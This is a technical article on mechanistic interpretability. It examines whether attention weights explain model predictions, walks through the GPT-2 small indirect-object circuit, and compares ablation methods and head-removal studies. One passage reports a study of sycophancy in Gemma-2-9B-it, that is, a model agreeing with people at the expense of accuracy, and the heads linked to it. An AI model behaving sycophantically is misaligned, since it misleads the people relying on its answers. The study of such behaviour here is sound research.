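A complete model can reach nearly the same predictions as the original with very different attention weights. On film reviews, one of the adversarial models had weights with an average divergence of 0.615 from the original's, close to the maximum. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Its predictions differed from the original's by 0.022 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.011 for a model trained only to imitate the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this can happen for some tasks, but they found that it took larger changes in the predictions than the text-by-text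 search had suggested.

The controls in "Attention is not not Explanation" make the earlier results less surprising. When models were trained with uniform attention, which gives every word the same weight, the F1 score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. If a model does nearly as well without choosing its weights, other weights will give similar predictions, and according to the paper, attention doesn't explain the answer in such cases. The original model was also retrained from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot between runs, so large adversarial changes there mean less.

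Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful to a different model. This model processed each word with no access to its neighbours, then averaged the results using weights from another source. These were its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
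| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped on all four tasks, which is good evidence that they pick out informative words. The adversarial weights were worse than uniform ones on both sets of film reviews. But they may still describe the adversarial model accurately, because its own recurrent network could have moved the important information to the positions it attends to. A model that processes each word separately couldn't use that information.

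Later researchers disagreed about how hard it is to find adversarial models. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that Wiegreffe and Pinter made it too hard. Their adversarial model had to copy even the original model's mistakes, which pushes it to learn the same patterns in the data and so to have similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), however, reports that the same training failed to produce different weights on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Many sets of weights can reproduce a yes-or-no prediction because it is a single number, but fewer can reproduce a prediction with many possible answers.

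### From one attention layer to many heads

In the recurrent models, everything that reached the final layer had to pass through the attention layer's weighted average. In GPT-2 small, one head supplies only one of the 157 vectors used to compute the logits. Changing that head's weights could leave the answer the same even if the head's output changed a lot, because other heads may supply the same information. But later components also use the head's output, so changing its weights could change the answer even if the head's direct effect on the logits stayed the same. This couldn't happen in a model where only the final layer came after the attention layer.

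The correlations that Jain and Wallace measured are weak evidence about transformers, which mix information between words to a different degree. But it does seem possible to train transformers to have misleading weights too. Brunner and colleagues cite 2019 work by Danish Pruthi and co-workers, who got models with self-attention, the kind transformers use, to show different attention patterns with very little loss of accuracy.

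In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) changed attention weights in Geneformer, a transformer with 18 layers of 18 heads that treats the genes active in a cell as its tokens. Kendiukhov ranked the 324 heads by how well their attention weights matched known cases of one gene regulating another, then made the weights uniform in the top five or top ten heads while leaving the value vectors alone. Predictive performance stayed at about 0.704.

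This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the attention patterns of those heads did not matter, because 0.704 measures how well attention weights in layer 13 predict the results of a laboratory experiment, not how accurate the model's own output is. In the experiment, biologists turned down 280 genes one at a time and recorded which other genes' activity changed. The figure is the probability that a gene that changed has a higher attention-based score than one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Scoring genes by how much their activity varies between cells, which requires no model, gave 0.881.

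Making the attention weights uniform in the top ten heads changed the score by 0.0002, while doing the same in ten random heads, as a control, changed it by about 0.003. Kendiukhov concludes from this and similar tests that the top-ranked heads matter less than random ones. However, changes made after layer 13 cannot affect attention weights in layer 13. Switching off every head in layer 14, for example, changed the score by exactly zero. The attention weights that best match known gene regulation tend to be in late layers, so several of the top-ranked heads may come too late to affect the score, while random heads are more likely to come early enough.

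Making the weights uniform in the top ten heads changed Geneformer's output logits over 20 times as much as doing so in ten random heads, though both changes were small. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study lacked a decisive positive control, meaning a test showing that the method can detect a known causal relationship. The study makes a good case that Geneformer's attention weights add almost nothing to simple gene statistics when predicting this experiment's results, but it doesn't show that different attention weights lead Geneformer to the same answer.

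### What counts as an explanation

Much of the 2019 disagreement was about the word "explanation". An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. Kadem and Zheng stress that it can be either without the other, since a model may use a method no person would think of. Jain and Wallace also wanted the explanation to be exclusive, or nearly so. They held that the words "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same negative prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention weights offer an explanation of a prediction, which need not be the only one.

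If the goal is a plausible explanation, it doesn't matter that other weights could give the same answer, and the right test is to ask people whether they find it plausible. The danger is that a convincing plot of the weights may increase people's trust in a model even when the plot is wrong about how the model works.

Whether an explanation based on attention weights is faithful depends on what it claims. A head that used the weights (0, 1, 0) took its output of 2 from the middle token, even though (0.5, 0, 0.5) would also have given 2. The alternative weights disprove the claim that the head had to attend to the middle token to produce that output. Likewise, a plot can correctly show that a head read mostly from the position of "Mary", but testing whether the model answered "Mary" because of this still requires an intervention.

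Adversarial weights are a poor test of whether an answer depends on the attention weights, because they are chosen to preserve the answer. They don't show that the answer would stay the same after a more ordinary change, such as moving the weight from "Mary" to "John". Shuffling the weights is a fairer test, since it doesn't favour either result. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights, the answers often changed little for film reviews but much more for notes from patients with diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly found that uniform attention lowered performance only a little on film reviews but more on diabetes, where the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. How much an answer depends on the attention weights therefore varies with the task and, within the diabetes task, with the answer.

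## How heads combine: a worked circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small gets from a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to its final scores for the next word. They called the task indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave". The model scored the right name above the other one in 99.3% of sentences, by 3.56 logits on average, and they attributed most of this success to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Researchers still test this 2022 result, so its strengths and gaps are unusually well documented.

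### An answer's score as a sum

Call the final residual stream at the last position $r$, and the component outputs that add up to it $c_1, c_2, \dots$. Before the unembedding, GPT-2 subtracts the average of the entries of $r$, divides by their spread $\sigma$, and rescales each entry by a learned amount. Every step except the division is linear, so one can fold those steps into $u$, the unembedding column for "Mary" minus the column for "John". Leaving out a constant that doesn't depend on the text,

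$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{r \cdot u}{\sigma} = \sum_i \frac{c_i \cdot u}{\sigma}$$

Each term approximates one component's direct effect by holding $\sigma$ fixed. If removing a component $c$ changes the divisor to $\sigma'$, its exact direct effect is

$$\frac{r \cdot u}{\sigma} - \frac{(r - c)\cdot u}{\sigma'}$$

and the approximation differs from it by $(r-c)\cdot u\,(1/\sigma' - 1/\sigma)$. The error therefore depends on how much all the other components contribute, as well as on how far the divisor moves.

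Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of ordinary text. The error averaged 49% of the size of the exact effect. They measured effects on the logit of the correct next token, and the error is probably smaller for a logit difference, where anything that raises or lowers all logits equally cancels out. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 small that divides by a fixed number instead of $\sigma$. That version was only slightly worse at predicting text, and its error was exactly zero.

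The terms of the sum can have either sign. Suppose two heads contribute 2.0 and 1.5, a third contributes −1.2, and everything else adds 0.7:

$$2.0 + 1.5 - 1.2 + 0.7 = 3.0$$

"Mary" is then about 20 times as probable as "John". Without the third head's term, the total would be 4.2, and "Mary" would be about 67 times as probable. The third head could still have a higher attention weight on "Mary" than either of the other two.

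A sum like this shows which components raised the score, but not why each component produced its output. The terms add up whether or not a proposed circuit is right. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes such a decomposition as an accounting identity that cannot test the circuit.

### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that directly affected the logit difference, then for earlier heads that influenced those, and so on. At each step they used path patching, replacing one head's output, along selected routes only, with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Their "direct" routes could pass through MLP layers but not other heads, so their measure is slightly broader than the term in the sum above.

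Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is a head in the tenth layer. The circuit has seven classes of head:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
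| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

Together they carry out a simple procedure: find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the other.

Two groups of heads detect the repetition. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". The induction heads depend on an earlier step, in which a previous-token head records at "went" that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", an induction head then attends to "went" because the word before it was "John". In other texts, induction heads help the model continue a repeated phrase by raising the score of the word that followed last time. Here, later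 heads use the induction heads' output as a signal that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to where it first appeared.

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this information to the final "to". On average, 0.51 of their attention at that position goes to the second "John". Their output there shifts the name movers' attention away from "John" and towards "Mary", and the name movers copy the name they attend to. The backup name movers mostly do little unless someone removes the name movers.

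The evidence is stronger for some classes than for others. Wang and colleagues confirmed on sequences of random tokens that the previous-token heads and two of the induction heads behave as their names suggest, but heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 have blurrier attention patterns. Wang and colleagues also did not work out how the induction heads' output comes to serve as a pointer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) later tested the grouping by exchanging the weights of pairs of heads, for 18 of the 26 heads, and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Heads of the same class were more interchangeable than heads of different classes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping scored 0.21 and random groupings averaged −0.28. This supports the classes, although heads within a class still differ considerably.

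### Where the name movers' weights come from

Suppose someone plots head 9.9's attention at the final "to" and sees most of the weight on "Mary". The query that led to that weight came from a residual stream that the S-inhibition heads had already changed.

When an earlier head writes a vector $o$ at some position, every later head at that position reads it along with everything else. If $x$ is the rest of the residual stream there, and one leaves normalisation aside, the later head's query is

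$$(x + o)\,W_Q = x W_Q + o W_Q$$

so its score for position $j$ shifts by $(oW_Q)\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $k_j$ is the key at $j$. Say that a name mover would otherwise give "Mary" and the first "John" the same score, and so weights of 0.5 each if no other position matters. If the S-inhibition heads lower the score of "John" by 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. The name mover's own matrices are the same in both cases.

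This is composition, meaning that one head's output forms part of another's input. It can work through queries, as here, or through keys or values. The induction heads depend on composition through keys, because the previous-token heads change the key at "went". The S-inhibition heads depend on composition through values, because they copy what the duplicate-token and induction heads wrote at the second "John". Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying an earlier component's output matrix by a later one's input matrix shows how much the later component could read of what the earlier one writes, even if they are many layers apart.

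When Wang and colleagues replaced what all four S-inhibition heads send to the name movers' queries, the name movers gave more weight to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They then asked what the S-inhibition heads were sending, and found two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal identifies where it first appeared. To separate the two, they ran the model on altered sentences and inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those runs into the original run. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John", for instance, reverses the position signal and leaves the token signal alone. These are the resulting logit differences, where a negative number means that the model preferred "John":

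| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone switched the model's preference to "John", while reversing the token signal alone only weakened its preference for "Mary". With both reversed, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", because the name movers now attended to "John" and copied it. The position signal seems to be relative, since lengthening the start of the sentence without changing the distance between the two occurrences of "John" left the logit difference at 3.57.

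The name movers' weights therefore don't explain why the model predicted "Mary". It predicted "Mary" because "John" appears twice, and a plot of head 9.9 gives little sign that the second "John" matters. The plot accurately shows where the head reads from, but finding out why it reads from there requires tracing back through at least two earlier stages of heads, whose attention patterns point to other words.

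### Two heads that attend to "Mary" and lower its score

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" from the final "to", but their direct effect on the logit difference is negative. To compare them with the name movers, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by each head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into scores for every token. This simulates the head putting all its attention on the name. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers copy names with the sign flipped. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' output, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

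With the 26-head circuit running alone, the logit difference was about 3.1. Removing both negative name movers from the circuit raised the difference to 4.07, so "Mary" went from about 22 times as probable as "John" to nearly 60 times. It is unclear why a model would learn such heads, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they make its predictions less confident, which would help because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

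The same attention weight on "Mary" can raise or lower the model's score for "Mary", depending on the head's value and output weights, which the attention plot doesn't show. Methods that average attention over heads, such as rollout, count the attention weights of heads 10.7 and 11.10 as support for the answer, even though both heads lower its score.

The name movers' attention weights, on the other hand, are informative. Their average weight on the right name was 0.59. Across 500 sentences, the more weight a name mover put on a name, the further its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Anyone who already knows that 9.9 copies names can tell from its attention pattern, with fair confidence, which name it is promoting. The knowledge that it copies names comes from the value-output part and from experiments, and it applies to these three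 heads on this task. Reading 10.7's pattern the same way would be wrong, because 10.7 lowers the logit of the name it attends to.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A plausible explanation involving 26 heads could still be wrong or incomplete, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. All three use mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences that have the same wording but three different names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about the kind of sentence. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit with all heads outside it ablated, and $F$ the average logit difference.

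**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. For example, a model might have two mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism from both would leave the circuit empty while the model still worked.

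**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing both $v$ and $K$ gives a noticeably different result from removing $K$ alone.

The circuit did reasonably well on minimality, though by a low standard: every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value under some choice of $K$. It also passed the easier versions of the completeness test, in which $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the sets that would make the circuit and the model differ most found one that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and no one could identify what the sets had in common. When those heads were removed, something outside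 the circuit's 26 heads evidently contributed much of the model's logit difference.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a cruder circuit, without the negative and backup name movers and with fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it did much worse when whole classes of heads were removed. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

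All three tests left the MLP layers running. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the model's preference, and ablating all the later ones together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The circuit describes how heads move information about names but doesn't explain the MLP layers' necessary contribution.

### How much the scores depend on the test

The 87% also depends on how one removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the procedure in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The score fell when they removed heads at every position instead of only where the circuit doesn't use them. It rose when they removed individual connections between components instead of whole heads, a method that matches the published circuit more closely. With connections removed at specific positions, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit typically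 preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual examples, which matters when explaining one particular answer.

Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Replacing heads' outputs with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes the test has to include the heads that supply it. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

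In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three stricter tests. They asked whether the circuit and the model outperform each other equally often, whether removing the circuit leaves nothing related to the task, and whether every connection is needed. The circuit failed all three, and the researchers could remove about 20% of its connections with little loss. It was still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it is far from an arbitrary selection of heads.

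### Sentences that the circuit gets wrong

If GPT-2 small rules out the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the proposed circuit, because the researchers used it to predict the weakness before they found it.

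But the model still gets most of these sentences right, which the simple procedure can't explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit alone on similar prompts, and it did better than the full model. With "Mary" mentioned twice, the logit difference was 2.72 for the circuit and 2.12 for the model. With "Mary" mentioned three times, it was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model.

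The test itself caused this, because it keeps the duplicate-token and induction heads active only at the second "John" and ablates them everywhere else. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive no signal that "Mary" is repeated too, and they always suppress "John". In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary", so its attention pattern there differs from its pattern in the isolated circuit.

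GPT-2 small also makes occasional mistakes on ordinary sentences. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether the circuit makes the same ones. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit answered correctly. An average logit difference barely reflects this disagreement, because the model gets less than 1% of the sentences wrong.

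Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would bring the errors back. Restoring 63 combinations of a head and a position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% in a fresh test, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind never got above 41.3%. This recovered 137 errors, and they traced how the errors arose:

- In 120 of the 137, it was enough to change what the S-inhibition heads contributed to the queries of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones. The wrong name then won.
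- The object being given played a part. In a sentence with "gave a bone to", they replaced the information that the restored heads took from "bone" with the information they would have taken from "snack". Substitutions like this one restored the right answer in 107 cases.
- In 35 cases, changing the name movers' keys at the right name's position was enough. The name movers then retrieved less from that position and the negative name movers retrieved more, and both changes favoured the wrong name.

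The third finding corrects the original work, which had set aside the name movers' keys on the guess that they were unlikely to matter much. In all of these cases, the name movers copied names as usual, and the error came from how other components had changed the name movers' queries and keys.

### How many heads it takes

The number 26 depends partly on the method used to find the heads. An automatic search in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected 61 heads for the same task, including 25 of the published 26. The other 36 have no published role and may be heads that Wang and colleagues missed or heads that the search included unnecessarily. Newer models can require far larger circuits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* applied the three tests to heads that let a model learn a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right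 label, and a set of 189 did better than the intact model.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that can change the model's answer. They paired each sentence with one that repeats the other name, which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". Then they ran the model on the first sentence, but replaced some heads' outputs at the final position with those from the second. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this switched the model's preference in more than 90% of 2,048 pairs. The smallest sufficient set in GPT-2 small had three of the model's 144 heads, so no single head or pair was enough.

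He and colleagues repeated the test on five models with the same architecture, which another group had trained from different random seeds. All six models chose the right name in 98.9 to 99.8% of cases, but in each of the five, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others three, although only their seeds differed.

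## Removing heads one at a time and in groups

The basic test of whether a head matters is to ablate it and measure how much the answer's score changes. This change is the head's total effect, including its effects through later heads and MLP layers. The result also depends on what researchers replace the head's output with and which other heads are still active.

### What to put in a head's place

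It helps to split a head's output on a text $x$ into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of texts, and $\delta(x)$ is whatever is particular to this text. The usual kinds of ablation treat the two parts differently:

| Ablation | Replacement | What happens to the two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes both |
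| Mean | $\mu$ | Keeps the average, removes $\delta(x)$ |
| Resample | The head's output on another text, chosen at random | Keeps the average, swaps $\delta(x)$ for another text's |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the model least | Removes $\delta(x)$, replaces the average with the best constant |

Suppose later components read a single number from a head, which is 5 when the first name in the sentence is repeated and 3 when the second name is. The average is 4, and only the deviation of 1 above or below it carries information. Zero ablation replaces the number with 0, a shift of 3 or 5 to a value that later components never received in training. Mean ablation supplies 4, which is much closer to the original value, although this head never writes 4 either. Resample ablation supplies a value the head does write, 5 or 3, but half the time it is the wrong one for the sentence, so it clearly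 signals the wrong name to later components.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement does damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the head supplied about this text. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make the model treat the text as a different one or put it in a state that no text would produce. Only deletion measures what the head contributed, so they look for the constant $a^*$ that leaves the model's output as close as possible to what it was:

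$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\,\big[\,\text{loss}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\,\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output and $M(x, a)$ is its output when the head writes $a$. No replacement chosen without regard to the text can do less damage on average than the best constant, $a^*$, because the average damage from a random replacement is an average over many constants. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be spoofing. There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from each component's average output and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

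On the Mary and John task, Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small in several ways. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the zeros themselves rather than from losing the component. The ablation method also affected which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching sentence with other names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

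But like mean ablation over the task's sentences, optimal ablation can preserve a signal that is the same in every sentence, such as that a name comes next. A head that only sends this signal would then appear to do nothing. Zero ablation would detect such a head but would cause more spoofing.

The choice between zeroing and mean ablation matters less for some heads than for others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Zeroing them lowered the score by 40.6 points and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6. Since mean ablation keeps the heads' average output $\mu$, most of the drop probably came from losing the part of their output that varies with the problem. In *Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast,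 mean ablation produced little difference between two groups of heads that the researchers expected to differ.

### Removing one head at a time

Early results suggested that most heads hardly matter. In 2019, Paul Michel and co-workers zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn in a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Michel (2020) reports in *Are sixteen heads really better than one?* that very few removals had any real effect on accuracy. In a few layers, the model did just as well with only one of the layer's 12 heads.

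Michel notes that these tests leave every other layer intact, so the damage could compound when heads are removed throughout the model. To check, the team estimated each head's importance from gradients and removed the least important ones first, across all layers at once. Depending on the model and the task, they could remove up to 60% of the heads without hurting performance, but they could not reduce every layer to one head. A head that can be removed harmlessly by itself may therefore become necessary once others are gone.

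Single-head tests are also easy to get wrong. In GPT-2's standard code, each head has its own 64 numbers only until the layer multiplies them by the output matrix, which mixes all 12 heads' contributions into every number. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed 64 numbers after this step. When GPT-2 small had to complete a repeated list of four words, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

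The measure of performance also affects what an ablation can show. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the lists right, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top choice. It got 0% on an addition task, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

With the correct method, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the word lists and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for heads drawn at random and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. The evidence that the five heads matter for copying in particular is weaker. Removing them also hurt performance on the addition task, and in a larger rerun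 the difference between the two tasks was well within the range produced by removing random heads.

Induction heads are known for completing repeated lists, yet none of the five heads is among the four induction heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Four of the five are in the first two layers. Induction heads may be able to replace one another, so that removing one has little effect. Zeroing a head in the first layers may also disturb all later computation. Huang notes that the unnatural zeros could cause part of the measured effect, and did not run mean ablation as a check.

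### Heads that attention statistics miss

If attention patterns were a good guide to a head's importance, researchers could identify the important heads without ablating any. Two studies from 2026 directly compared attention patterns with the effects of ablation.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a missing number in a table from the table's other rows. They measured how concentrated each head's attention was by its entropy, scaled from 0 (all the weight on one position) to 1 (equal weights). In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 both had an entropy of 0.22. But when the model had to predict $a \times b + c$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$, removing head 2 moved the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, while removing head 0 had almost no effect. Removing head 2 moved the prediction about five times as much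 as removing any head with a different number, in any layer.

The effect of head 0.2 is small in absolute terms, and Gupta and colleagues used only two artificial datasets. Entropy also shows only that both heads focused on a few positions, not which ones, so a full attention plot might have revealed a difference between them. Still, the result shows that sharp focus alone does not identify the important heads.

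Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used a wider range of statistics to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure and told it to respond in character. Three characters were agreeable, one out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict, and a fourth was neutral. They compared the agreeable characters with the neutral one on six measures for 96 heads across six layers, including how concentrated each head's attention was, how far back it reached, how much of it went to the description of the character, and the length of the head's output vector.

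None of the six measures marked head 30.7 as unusual, but it stood out when the researchers zeroed heads one by one. Removing it changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.34 times as much for the warm character as for the other two on average. Head 26.12's attention shifted more than any other head's when the model played an agreeable character, yet removing it barely changed the output. Jain and colleagues conclude that this shift resulted from the model being in character and did not help cause its answers.

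They also call head 30.7 the most sycophancy-specific head they found, but their evidence for this is weaker. They divided the effect of zeroing the head by the effect of mean ablation and got 13 to 23, which they take to mean that the average cannot replace its output. But a high ratio means that mean ablation did far less damage than zeroing, so most of the head's effect came from its average output $\mu$, which is the same in every text. Head 30.7 still shows that attention statistics can miss a head that affects the output, but this ratio doesn't show that the head responds to sycophancy.

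### A blue strawberry

The two studies above mostly removed single heads. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) removed the same heads one at a time and as a group, and the results were very different.

Lietzow and colleagues studied vision-language models, which take an image along with text. Each image showed a familiar object in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The researchers asked either "What color is this strawberry here?", which tests whether the model can read the colour from the image, or "What color is a strawberry usually?", which tests general knowledge. The five models did well on the first question but answered the second correctly for only 18 to 56% of the recoloured images. Their wrong answers were usually the colour shown in the image. For the rest of the study, the researchers kept only the images for which a model answered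 both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 images per model.

To find heads that help choose between the two colours, they took each head's output at the final position under one question and inserted it into the run with the other question. They selected the heads that shifted the answer unusually far, which came to 2.5 to 4.8% of each model's heads. Most of these were "promoting" heads, which moved the answer towards the one that fitted the inserted output. The rest moved it the other way. Then they zeroed all of a model's promoting heads at the final position and counted how often the answer flipped from the right colour to the competing one:

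| Model | Heads removed | "Usually" answers that flipped | "Here" answers that flipped | "Usually" flips from the leading single head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% | 18.1% |

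Without these heads, a model that had correctly answered that strawberries are usually red would mostly answer "blue". General damage probably doesn't explain this, because a damaged model should also have made mistakes about the colour in the image. Removing the heads that moved the answer the other way flipped at most 19.2% of the "usually" answers. The same procedure selected most of the same promoting heads for images that tested knowledge other than colour, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and removing them flipped 38 to 59% of the knowledge-based answers. Those tests used only 17 to 33 images per model, and for LLaVA-NeXT the difference between the two questions could have been due to chance.

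Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models report what is in the image by default and need a small set of heads to override that default. Their evidence is strong for the override but weaker for the default, because they chose the heads by how they responded when the question changed. When they instead chose heads by how they responded when the image changed, removing those heads flipped 40.6% of the "here" answers in Qwen-VL 3B and only 1.4% of the "usually" answers. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen-VL 7B showed the same pattern. So in at least some of these models, answers about the image also depend on certain heads.

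### What attention showed in these models

In the Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT models, attention plots would have given a useful hint. The selected heads put more of their attention on the image when the question was about the image, by 0.19 to 0.24 on average. In PaliGemma, the share was between 0.5 and 0.9 under both questions and hardly changed, yet removing its promoting heads flipped even more answers than removing those of the other models. Lietzow and colleagues infer that these heads read from the same places under both questions but find different information there. But they added up the attention over the whole image, so it could still have moved between parts of the image.

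Measuring only direct effects would also have missed many of these heads. A few late heads wrote the answer's colour directly into the residual stream, but most of the selected heads did not, so they must have affected the answer through later components.

### When no single head flips the answer

In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when the researchers removed the whole group of heads did not flip when they removed any one of those heads alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and head 15.7 accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Testing heads only one at a time would have given roughly the right conclusion about PaliGemma 3B, but would have suggested that no head in Qwen-VL 7B mattered much.

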